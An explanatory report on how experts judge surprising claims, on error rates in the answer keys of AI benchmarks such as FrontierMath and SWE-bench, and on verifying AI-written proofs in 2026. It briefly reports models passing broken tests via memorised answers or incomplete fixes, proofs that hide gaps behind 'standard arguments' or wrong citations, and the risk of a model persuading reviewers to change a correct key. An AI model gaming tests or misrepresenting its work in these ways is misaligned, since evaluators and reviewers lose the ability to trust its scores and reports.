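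Whether geologists accepted continental drift also depended on where they worked. According to Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents*, a larger fraction accepted it in Europe's colonies and former colonies than in Europe, and the historian Henry Frankel attributes such differences to local geology. South African geologists could examine rocks that closely match those of Brazil, which most American geologists only read about.

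Still, the sceptics had some good reasons. Wegener believed he had measurements of Greenland moving away from Europe by metres a year, but the true rate is about two centimetres a year.

Evidence from the sea floor changed most geologists' minds. The Earth's magnetic field reverses at irregular intervals, and volcanic rock records the field's direction as it cools. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews, of Cambridge University, argued that if new sea floor forms at an underwater ridge and spreads out on both sides, the magnetic stripes on one side should mirror those on the other. Other researchers, who were not trying to test continental drift, had dated the reversals from lava on land. If the sea floor moves two centimetres a year away from the ridge, a reversal 700,000 years ago should leave a boundary 14 kilometres away on each side. By 1966 ships had found stripes that matched the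 dates at several ridges, and within about two years most geologists accepted that continents move, more than 50 years after the idea was proposed.

### Quasicrystals

In April 1982 the materials scientist Dan Shechtman, working at a US government laboratory, fired electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. The electrons formed a pattern of sharp spots that looked the same after a tenth of a turn. The sharp spots meant that the atoms were well ordered. Crystallographers believed that well-ordered atoms always form a repeating pattern, like wallpaper, but a repeating pattern cannot have this symmetry.

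No repeating pattern can look the same after a tenth of a turn. If one did, it would also look the same after four tenths, or two fifths, of a turn. Suppose the shortest shift that carries the pattern onto itself has length 1. Turning that shift through two fifths of a circle would give another shift that also works, and so would combining the two. But the combined shift would move the pattern by only 0.618, which is less than the shortest possible shift.

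The theorem is correct, but it covers only patterns that repeat, and atoms can follow a strict rule without repeating. For example, a row can start with a long gap, L, and grow by repeatedly replacing every L with LS and every S with L, where S is a short gap. The first steps give LS, LSL, LSLLS and LSLLSLSL. The rule fixes every gap, yet the row never repeats, and atoms spaced this way also produce sharp spots. Shechtman's critics, like ChatGPT on First Proof's Problem 5, had applied a correct theorem to a case it does not cover.

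The New Economy's *Stigma of the Nobel Prize* retells Shechtman's memories of humiliation, and by his own account the leader of his research group asked him to leave the group. One journal rejected his paper before *Physical Review Letters* published it in November 1984. The popular picture of one man against his whole profession fits the two and a half years before publication better than the period after it, when other laboratories soon reproduced the pattern and physicists began to explain it.

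Shechtman's most prominent opponent was Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, who argued that Shechtman had seen several ordinary crystals grown together at angles, which can imitate a forbidden symmetry. In 1987 researchers grew single quasicrystals, as the new solids were called, large enough for X-ray tests. The tests showed the same symmetry, and crystallographers trusted X-rays more than electron microscopes. Pauling never accepted the discovery, but in 1992 the International Union of Crystallography dropped repetition from its definition of a crystal.

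### The bacterial cause of ulcers

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in stomach samples. He and a younger doctor, Barry Marshall, then studied 100 patients and reported in 1984 that all 13 with an ulcer of the duodenum, the part of the gut just below the stomach, carried the bacteria. They suggested that the bacteria helped to cause ulcers. Most doctors blamed acid and stress. Drugs that reduce acid did heal ulcers, although the ulcers usually came back. Doctors also believed that bacteria could not live in stomach acid. A 1954 American study of more than 1,000 stomach samples had seemed to confirm this, probably because it used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly.

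Barry Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria in 1984. His stomach became inflamed, but he did not develop an ulcer, so the experiment did not prove his case, contrary to legend. His profession did not simply ignore him, and other laboratories soon found the bacteria, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in their own patients. It was still unclear whether the bacteria caused ulcers or merely settled in damaged stomachs.

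To test whether the bacteria caused ulcers, researchers had to kill them and see whether the ulcers returned. In a trial that Marshall and colleagues published in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 21% of patients cleared of the bacteria and 84% of those still infected. In an Austrian trial published in 1993, ulcers returned in 8% of patients given antibiotics and 86% of those given a placebo. In 1994, a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. That was ten years after the 1984 paper, but each trial needed about a year of follow-up, so prejudice explains only part of the delay.

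### What happens to rejected work

Historians choose cases like these because the rejected claim was right. In *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries*, Campanario (2009) gathered more of them from Nobel lectures, autobiographies and interviews. He found 19 future laureates whose discoveries met scepticism from other scientists, and 24 who had trouble with editors or referees. He warns that his sample is not systematic, so his counts cannot show how often this happens.

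Only some of these rejections came from disbelief. A referee of the paper on superfluid helium-3, which led to the 1996 physics prize, said that the system could not do what its discoverers suggested. All three referees of a paper on RNA that acts as an enzyme attacked words such as "catalysis". But in the most famous example, *Nature* rejected Hans Krebs's 1937 paper on the citric acid cycle mainly for lack of space. The journal already had enough letters to fill its columns for seven or eight weeks, and it offered to keep his until there was room. He sent it to another journal, which published it within two months. Inquirer's *Not so fast* reports that *Nature* also mentioned competition for space in 1992, when it turned down a paper by Peter Ratcliffe, who won a Nobel prize 27 years later. Sometimes the referee was right, as when one found mistakes in Robert Laughlin's first theory of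 the fractional quantum Hall effect, a strange behaviour of electrons in strong magnetic fields.

To measure how well editors and referees choose, researchers have to follow ordinary papers too. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, tracked 1,008 manuscripts sent to three leading medical journals. The journals accepted 62, and 808 were eventually published somewhere. The journals chose well on the whole, since papers with better referee reports were later cited more. But they rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them without consulting a referee.

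Statsguy's *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research* objects that the journals rejected nearly everything. If each of the 14 papers had the average manuscript's 6.2% chance of acceptance, there was about a 40% chance that the journals would reject them all. The chance is nearer a third if the calculation covers only papers that eventually appeared. On that second calculation, it would have been below 3% if the journals had been three times as likely to accept one of these papers as an average one. The result therefore does not show a bias against outstanding work, but it does suggest that the journals had little ability to spot it. However, citations are a crude measure of quality, and the editor of one of the journals, the *BMJ*, pointed out that editors may turn down an excellent paper because it does not suit their readers.

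Other evidence suggests that referees judge ordinary work fairly well. Clancy's *What does peer review know* describes a study of economics journals in which papers that referees rated more highly were more likely to end up among the most cited, and the ratings predicted citations even among rejected papers. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that rejected papers later published in another journal received, on average, 40.3% as many citations as the median paper there.

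### Scores for novel proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition for research on hormone-related diseases. Each of 142 medical researchers scored about 15 randomly assigned short proposals from a pool of 150, without knowing who had written them. The study measured novelty by the subject keywords each proposal combined. More novel proposals got lower scores overall because the most novel fifth scored poorly. Among the less original proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

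The result on novelty is weaker than the random assignment suggests, because nobody can assign novelty at random. It rests on the 689 of 2,130 judge-proposal pairs for which Boudreau and colleagues could adjust for applicants' publication records and other differences. They also cannot rule out that very novel ideas fail more often.

Their stronger finding is that researchers who worked closest to a proposal's topic scored it about one point lower, on a ten-point scale, than those who worked furthest from it. Boudreau and colleagues think the closest experts notice more faults. If so, the people best able to judge a piece of work also give it the lowest scores, and an editor who replaced generalists with specialists would get better checking and more rejections.

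Journals seem to treat novelty differently. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing*, examined more than 27,000 manuscripts sent to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They counted a manuscript as novel if it cited combinations of journals that are rarely cited together. The acceptance rate averaged 32%, and was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth of manuscripts than for the least novel fifth. One possible reason is that a finished paper, unlike a proposal, contains results that can persuade a sceptic. But a paper can cite an unusual mix of journals without contradicting the textbooks, so the study provides little evidence about cases like Shechtman's.

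Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking*, separate novelty from risk. Across 103,164 NIH grant cycles, novel work won renewal more often. Risky work, such as work that disrupted existing knowledge or departed from the scientist's own earlier research, won renewal less often, by 4.0 to 11.1 percentage points depending on the measure of risk. They accept that funders may be right to demand more of risky projects, but the risky projects that won renewal led to more citations in patents, which suggests that funders demanded too much.

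### Move 37

AlphaGo played its best-known move in March 2016, in the second of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. On move 37 it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, next to one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Go teachers usually advise against this because it lets the opponent take too much territory along the side. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating live, said he did not know whether the move was good or bad, and his fellow commentator thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance that a human would play there at about one in 10,000. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before he replied, and he lost the game.

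Cameras recorded the experts' doubts about AlphaGo's move before anyone knew the result, so hindsight cannot have exaggerated them. But the doubts did not last. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo some months earlier, also found the move strange at first, but within minutes he was calling it beautiful because he had worked out how the stone supported others across the board. The experts would not have found the move, but at least one of them could judge it once he stopped comparing it with what people usually play. AlphaGo's win is weaker evidence that the move was good than it seems, since AlphaGo might have won without it.

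AlphaGo made the same kind of mistake in the fourth game, when Lee played a move to which it had also given about one chance in 10,000. Its evaluation did not show that it was losing until several moves later. A program trained on past games can misjudge a surprising move just as people do.

### Why sceptics are usually right

Most claims that contradict everything known are wrong. The referees who rejected Baruch Blumberg's paper on the hepatitis B virus complained that he was proposing one more candidate virus when there were already many. They were wrong about his virus, but the earlier candidates gave them good reason to doubt it. The New Economy's article about Shechtman also mentions the physicists who had announced, a month earlier, that subatomic particles seemed to have travelled faster than light. In 2011 an outsider might have thought both stories equally incredible, but within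 months the physicists had traced their result to a loose cable.

Bornmann and Daniel (2010) argue in *The Usefulness of Peer Review for Selecting Manuscripts for Publication* that nobody can tell how useful referees are without knowing what share of submissions deserve publication. Suppose a referee accepts half of the true claims she sees and 5% of the false ones. If 1% of 10,000 claims are true, she rejects 50 of the 100 true claims and 9,405 of the 9,900 false ones, so only about 0.5% of the claims she rejects are true. Only 50 of the 545 claims she accepts are true, which also seems to justify her strictness. These percentages would be very different if more of the claims were true.

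| Share of claims that are true | True claims she rejects | False claims she rejects | Share of rejected claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 9,405 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 500 | 8,550 | 6% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 4,750 | 34% |
| 70% | 3,500 | 2,850 | 55% |
| 90% | 4,500 | 950 | 83% |

In every row, the referee rejects 50% of true claims and 95% of false ones, so her rejection roughly halves the odds that a claim is true. A claim that started at odds of one in a hundred is then almost certainly false, but one that started at even odds still has about a one in three chance of being true. Once about two thirds of the claims are true, most of those she rejects are true.

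If an expert is especially suspicious of claims without precedent, others learn less from her verdict. Suppose she accepts only 10% of true claims of this kind and 5% of false ones. If half the claims are true, 49% of those she rejects are true, so her rejection is almost no evidence that a claim is false.

GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems in First Proof's October round, which corresponds to the 70% row. Its success rate on unsolved problems is probably much lower, by an amount that depends on the problems. But a mathematician who learned how skeptical to be from the cranks who write to mathematics departments, or from the AI models of 2024, may now be rejecting a lot of correct work. She would have to adjust her skepticism for each new model and each kind of problem.

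Human authors can limit the damage from a wrong rejection by persisting. Campanario concludes that revolutionary work may need persistence, and all 14 papers that Siler and colleagues tracked appeared in another journal. An AI system that produces hundreds of answers may have nobody to argue for each one, so a wrong rejection could be final.

### What shortens resistance

Most experts in these disputes changed their minds soon after somebody found a check that did not depend on what they expected. For continental drift, the check was whether magnetic stripes on the sea floor matched the dates of the lava. For ulcers, it was whether they came back after treatment. The check on drift took half a century to find, and most geologists then accepted the theory within about two years.

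The geneticist Mario Capecchi's grant applications show the same change on a smaller scale. In 1980 he asked the NIH for money to test whether he could alter a chosen gene in mammalian cells. The reviewers refused because they thought the chance of the new DNA finding its matching sequence was vanishingly small. By 1984 he had good evidence that it could, and he applied to the same panel again. Its reply began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice."

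The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Pauling fits this description, as does the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who opposed continental drift until his death in 1989. But most of their colleagues changed their minds.

Anyone who can follow a proof can use it to check a result, whether or not they expected the result. In 2026, mathematicians accepted an AI-made disproof that most experts had not expected. An experiment can provide the same kind of check for a claim about the world. If an AI system gives a surprising conclusion without a proof or a test that anyone can run, a judge has to rely mostly on her expectations.

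## How often expert-written test questions are wrong

Most tests of AI systems are graded with an answer key, a list of the answers that the test writers consider correct. A program compares each answer with the key and marks anything different as a mistake, however good the reasoning behind it. People near the top of their fields write the keys for the hardest tests, so errors in those keys are some of the best evidence of how reliable experts are at the limits of their knowledge. This evidence needs careful interpretation because auditors chose which questions to check in very different ways and did not all count the same things as errors.

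### Mathematics problems

FrontierMath is a test of very difficult mathematics from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. More than 60 mathematicians helped to develop the problems, and experts reviewed each one for mistakes and ambiguity (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). When reviewers checked a random sample again, they found errors in about one problem in 20.

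The estimate rose sharply in May 2026, when Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review with AI help had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It said people would check the problems before it published new scores. The corrected version came out a month later. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. It called the errors "small but critical" in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

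If the 2024 and 2026 reviews counted the same kind of error, the second reviewers in 2024 found only about one error in eight. That estimate is rough, because Epoch AI added the hardest problems after 2024 and may have applied a stricter standard in 2026. The *BMJ*'s referees found nearly three in ten of the major errors planted in a paper.

The hardest problems had errors slightly less often than the easier ones. Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in the three easier tiers (43%) and 19 of the 50 research-level problems in Tier 4 (38%). But it removed a larger share of the faulty problems in Tier 4, seven of 19, compared with five of 128 in the easier tiers. Perhaps nobody could establish the right answers to those seven, or perhaps the problems were too easy once corrected.

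### Questions chosen because AI failed them

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, collected the questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. Their paper in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes the selection. The organisers tried each question on several leading AI models and rejected those the models could answer. Reviewers with graduate degrees examined the rest in two rounds. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each.

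In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for science, audited the test's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using independent experts and its own AI agent that searches published papers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of this element, each lasting about a thousandth of a second. FutureHouse objected that lists of the Earth's noble gases don't include oganesson and that it may not be a gas.

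An answer that contradicts the literature isn't always wrong, especially since contributors could use their own unpublished research. But The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the original expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

Scale AI had already offered rewards for reports of serious errors, a month after it announced the test. After the audit, it ran its own check and estimated the error rate at 18%. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

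The selection method could produce an error rate like this even if experts rarely made mistakes. When a question has a wrong key, a model that answers it correctly appears to fail, so nearly every such question passes the filter. The organisers logged about 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed. If each attempt was a different question and 18% of those that passed had wrong keys, there would be 2,340 wrong keys, or only 3.3% of the questions that contributors tried. The true share is probably higher, because contributors may have tried several versions of the same question and reviewers should have removed some of the errors. Even so, the 18% rate reflects the filter more than how often chemists make mistakes in chemistry.

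David Rein and colleagues checked GPQA, their older multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, by asking specialists to answer questions in their own subject without seeing the key. The specialists matched the key 65% of the time, or 74% after allowing for clear mistakes that they recognised once they saw the question writer's answer. The other 26% is a rough upper limit on the test's error rate, because it includes questions that the specialists got wrong without realising it as well as questions with wrong keys.

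### Programming tasks

In SWE-bench, a model receives the code of a real software project and a description of a fault or missing feature. It must change the code so that hidden tests, which serve as the answer key, run without failures. In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and used the reviews to choose 500 for a cleaner version called SWE-bench Verified.

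OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, those that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious faults. That rate applies only to tasks that a capable model often failed, where faulty tests are bound to be common. The 82 tasks are 16% of all 500, and the 362 that the engineers did not examine may also contain faults.

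OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer test of longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that test too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision on each, finding 200 broken. Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken.

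| Test | What the auditors checked | Share with faults | Limits of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 2024 | A random sample | About 5% | The reviewers probably missed most errors |
| FrontierMath, 2026 | All 350 problems, with AI help | 42% | AI may miss errors in problems it can't solve |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 321 chemistry and biology questions | About 30% (Scale AI's own check: 18%) | The models' failures had already selected the questions |
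| GPQA | Questions that specialists answered unaided | At most about 26% | Includes the specialists' own mistakes |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | 59.4% | At least 16% of the full 500 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 flagged tasks out of 731 | 27% to 34% of the 731 | Nobody examined the other 445 in depth |

The 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified cannot be compared with the 42% for FrontierMath, because the first covers a sample of suspicious tasks and the second covers a whole test. The figures for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro both cover whole tests, but an error in a mathematical answer is a different kind of failure from a badly written software test.

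### Kinds of error

The most obvious error is a wrong answer in the answer key. It is also the only kind that clearly shows the expert got the subject wrong.

In other cases the question leaves out something a solver needs, or has a second meaning that its author didn't notice. One SWE-bench Verified task came from a code change that fixed three faults, but its description mentions only one. Models often fixed that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two. Of the 138 audited tasks, 26 had tests for features their descriptions didn't mention. In mathematics, the first of FrontierMath's public sample problems included a formula that made no sense, and a reader pointed this out to the author after publication.

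An answer key can also allow only one of several valid answers. In another SWE-bench Verified task, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions. A programmer who solved the problem but chose another name would fail. This was the most common fault in the audit, affecting 49 of the 138 tasks.

Finally, the automatic grader may be wrong even when the question and answer key are correct. The team that cleaned up Omni-MATH, a collection of more than 4,000 competition problems, edited 14.6% of the problems and then compared two AI models as graders. When the two disagreed on a sound question, one of them, Omni-Judge, was wrong 96.4% of the time. The graders also disagreed more often on harder problems. Humanity's Last Exam also uses an AI model to compare answers with the key.

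Software tests can also accept incomplete work. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, and the AI agents chose it for 4.1%. This fault raises a model's score, while most of the others lower it.

### How wrong keys change the scores

Suppose 10% of a test's answer keys are wrong and a model answers 95% of the questions correctly. If its wrong answers never match the wrong keys, the model scores 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%. The grading program marks the other 14.5% of its answers as mistakes. But 9.5% of all its answers are correct answers graded against a wrong key, so about two thirds of its marked mistakes are correct.

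In general, if a model's true accuracy is *a* and the share of wrong keys is *w*, its score is *a*(1 − *w*), and the share of its marked mistakes that are really correct is

*aw* / (1 − *a*(1 − *w*)).

| True accuracy | Score with 10% wrong keys | Marked mistakes that are correct | Score with 30% wrong keys | Marked mistakes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 9% | 35% | 23% |
| 80% | 72% | 29% | 56% | 55% |
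| 95% | 85.5% | 66% | 66.5% | 85% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 91% | 69.3% | 97% |

Wrong answer keys hardly matter while models are weak, because most of the answers marked wrong really are wrong. As models improve, a developer who reads the answers marked wrong to learn where a model fails will mostly be reading correct ones. Wrong keys should not change the ranking of models, because they lower every score by the same proportion. Epoch AI reports that scores on the corrected FrontierMath were higher across the board while the rankings stayed similar. But wrong keys shrink the gaps between models. With 30% wrong keys, a true difference of four points shows up as 2.8, which is easy to mistake for random variation.

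Wrong answer keys also limit the highest possible score. If no correct answer could match the key on the 19 faulty Tier 4 problems, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the original version. So part of the gap between the 31.3% that Marro and colleagues cited and a perfect score came from errors in the test.

It is harder to say how much of any particular rise comes from the corrections. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, reports that GPT-5.5 went from about 35% on the original Tier 4 to 72.5% on the corrected one. The post attributes most of the rise to the corrections, though it warns that the two figures come from different times and have wide margins of error. The corrections can only just account for a rise of this size. Epoch AI normally leaves out the two public problems, so 35% would be 17 of 48. If GPT-5.5 had solved all 12 corrected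 problems and kept every earlier success, it would have had 29 of 41, or 71%. Either the model solved every problem with a corrected key, or it did better on the second attempt for other reasons. The first is more plausible than it sounds, because a review with AI help is most likely to notice a wrong key on a problem that AI can solve.

If 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks could score at most 70%, but the best models reached 80.3%. They must be passing some of the broken tasks, perhaps with incomplete fixes, lucky guesses or knowledge of the original code. OpenAI found evidence of such knowledge on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter that the task never mentions, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter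 from the software's release notes. Faulty tests of this kind give higher scores to models that saw the answers in training.

### Haste or the limits of expertise

These audits might mean that experts are already failing as judges. Professional mathematicians, including some of the best in the world, wrote FrontierMath's problems and other mathematicians checked them, yet two in five had errors. Three engineers reviewed each candidate task for SWE-bench Verified, over 5,000 reviews in all, and at least 82 of the 500 tasks that OpenAI kept were faulty. For years developers mistook some badly posed questions for hard ones, as Marro and colleagues predicted.

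The errors may instead come from haste and cheap review, in which case developers can fix them by spending more. This explanation fits Humanity's Last Exam best. Its organisers paid for questions that defeated AI models, and the prize money averaged $200 per question in the final test. The explanation also fits the programming tests, which use checks that programmers wrote for their colleagues' code, not as exams. Anyone who runs the code can see that a test requires a function name the task doesn't mention, so these faults are weak evidence of how much engineers know.

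FrontierMath is a better test of the two explanations, because haste explains its errors less well. According to Epoch AI, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. At one working day each, solving all 350 problems again would take about a year and a half of work, and no one person could solve them all. Having a reviewer read the author's solution took much less time, but a reader can easily miss a small slip. Errors were also no more common in Tier 4 than in the easier tiers, which suggests that they were slips. If experts were making mistakes because the mathematics was beyond them, the research-level problems should have had more errors.

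GPT-6 Astra's score on the corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath is further evidence that experts can still write a sound answer key. The model matched the key on 40 of 41 problems (97.6%). The problems are designed so that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right, so when the model and the key independently reach the same answer, that is strong evidence that the answer is correct. The evidence would be weaker if the model had seen some of the keys. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has access to part of it.

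AI did much of the work of finding the errors. The automated filter flagged 286 SWE-bench Pro tasks, and the engineers judged 249 of them (87%) to be broken. They formed their own opinion of each task before they looked at the filter's analysis, which makes their agreement more convincing. The filter also saved labour. Five reviews of each flagged task come to 1,430, or about six per broken task, whereas the audit of SWE-bench Verified took at least 828 reviews, or about ten per faulty task. On FrontierMath, the AI-assisted flags in May covered a third of the 350 problems, or about 117. Even if every flag was right, that is at most about 80% of the 147 problems that Epoch AI eventually corrected or removed. Nobody has published a similar breakdown for Humanity's Last Exam, where FutureHouse combined its agent's findings with the experts'.

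The audits therefore support a narrower conclusion than either explanation. Experts often miss an error in a question that looks sound, but they can usually confirm it once somebody points it out, as in Marro and colleagues' disputes over single errors. An answer key that has only passed an ordinary review deserves much less trust than one that somebody has independently derived again.

Relying on AI to point out errors in test questions is risky. If a model persuades reviewers to change a correct answer key, its score will rise and the change will look like a successful correction. For software, reviewers can guard against this by running the code. For a mathematical problem, somebody has to work out the answer without starting from the model's solution, which is the work reviewers avoided the first time.

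AI help also finds the fewest errors in the hardest problems, where the test matters most. A model can show that an answer key is wrong only if it can solve the problem, so when no model gets the keyed answer, the key may be wrong or the problem may just be very hard. GPT-6 Astra's success has nearly removed that doubt for the current FrontierMath. Mathematicians who write a harder test will face the same doubt, with fewer colleagues who can check their answers.

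## Who could check the AI proofs of 2026

An open problem has no known solution to compare an AI system's claimed proof with, so somebody has to read the proof, or at least make sure that a computer has checked the right statement. In 2026 mathematicians and physicists faced this task for hundreds of AI results.

### First Proof

In February, eleven mathematicians published *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a set of ten questions from their own research. Most came from lemmas, the intermediate steps in longer papers. The mathematicians had proofs of about five pages or less that had never appeared online, and they gave everyone about a week to try the questions on AI systems before releasing the proofs.

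In the team's tests, the best public models answered two of the ten problems. OpenAI and Google each posted answers to all ten. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, five of OpenAI's answers and six of Google's appeared to be correct, though experts disagreed about one of Google's. Together, the two companies solved as many as eight problems, at least in part. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, people chose the best of a few attempts for some problems, so a person had already judged those answers.

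There was no formal grading, so mathematicians discussed the answers on an online forum and reached an informal consensus. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Some wrong answers cited a published result as if it were stronger than it is, and others had a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said of such errors, "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" When an author uses the vocabulary well, a referee can usually assume that elementary mistakes are unlikely and skim some steps. She has to check those steps in AI answers.

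Even someone who knew the answer to a problem could have trouble telling where an AI's solution came from. Tamara Kolda, who contributed the tenth question, saw two AI systems solve it with a technique that was not in her own solution, and neither cited a source. Kolda writes in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that only the similarity of the two answers made her suspect they drew on a published result, which she then had to find herself.

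The organisers ran the systems themselves for the June round. Abouzaid and colleagues report that thirty referees graded 39 answers of up to 12 pages in two days at Harvard. Each answer got two or three reports, depending on how intricate it looked. If all thirty referees worked both days, each report took on average half to three quarters of a working day.

The referees passed at least one answer to seven of the ten problems. A pass meant that the answer was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An answer with a mathematical gap could pass only if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix the gap without her checking the correction. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, a geometry question.

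Many referees noticed that the answers explained the routine parts in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest steps, sometimes with a phrase such as "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that did not contain the claimed result. A referee may therefore read several correct but unnecessary pages before reaching the gap.

Sources differ on how many problems the best system answered correctly in June. *ProofCouncil* (2026), by the team that built the system, counts six, whereas First Proof's comparison with the October round implies seven. A technical fault left the system without an answer to Problem 6, and the two counts may treat that problem differently.

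First Proof reports that in the October round, each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. Systems now lost points for wrong answers, to encourage them to decline problems they could not solve. But correct answers were not always readable. Even ProofCouncil, the best system, received a negative average score for exposition on about a third of its answers.

### The unit distance disproof

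In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs. On a grid with whole-number coordinates, a point far from the edge has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 can be written as 0 + 25, 9 + 16, 16 + 9 and 25 + 0, and each coordinate difference can be positive or negative. Some larger distances have more such pairs, and shrinking the grid turns the chosen distance into 1. As the grid grows, the number of pairs divided by *n* also grows, but more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most experts agreed.

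In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Its proof replaces the whole numbers with a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems, in which far more elements have length one. Known results in algebraic number theory guarantee that suitable systems exist. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a simplified version of the proof. It shows that, for arbitrarily large *n*, some arrangements of *n* points have at least *n*^(1 + ε) pairs at distance one, with ε about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Since ε stays fixed as *n* grows, the conjecture is false. Nobody could have checked this by drawing the points, because the guaranteed number of pairs reaches twice *n* only when *n* has more than 10³⁶ digits.

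Two researchers at OpenAI asked Litt to check the proof because he knew the relevant number theory. He knew little about the unit distance problem, but he writes that it "did not take long" to convince himself that the proof was correct. He and eight other mathematicians then published their reflections and their own version of the proof, which is about four pages long. One of them, Will Sawin, saw that the construction needed only one carefully chosen prime number instead of the many the model had used.

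Litt's quick verdict suggests that work joining two specialities can have more judges than the bell-curve model predicts. Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, lists what a person would have needed to find the construction, including serious interest in the problem, a willingness to bet that Erdős was wrong and knowledge of a difficult part of number theory. A checker needed mainly the number theory, because the geometry is a short counting argument. But the quick verdict also depended on OpenAI knowing whom to ask.

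Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and another of the nine, wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail. He added that if the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, had asked him for a quick opinion on such a paper by a human author, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". He was judging the result's importance and left its correctness to people who had understood the proof. Mathematicians often divide the work this way, which is safe as long as at least one reader has checked the details, as Litt had. But each reader may assume that somebody else did.

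The disproof surprised Gowers, who had thought a little about the problem but never considered looking for a counterexample. Bloom believes most human effort had gone into proving the conjecture. The mathematicians still accepted the result because they had a short proof to read.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with answers to 372 open problems. Lean had checked the main results for about 156 of the problems (42%), which left about 216 for people to check. OpenAI acknowledged that some of those answers might contain errors.

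OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more to repair proofs, correct claims or clarify assumptions. Reports differ on who found the errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays the company's statement that it found them in an internal audit, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

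The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this is not an error rate, because four days of corrections include only the errors found by then. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, of Imperial College London, began by going through 30 number theory manuscripts and considered seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, of the University of Connecticut, found even the list of abstracts overwhelming, at about 40 pages.

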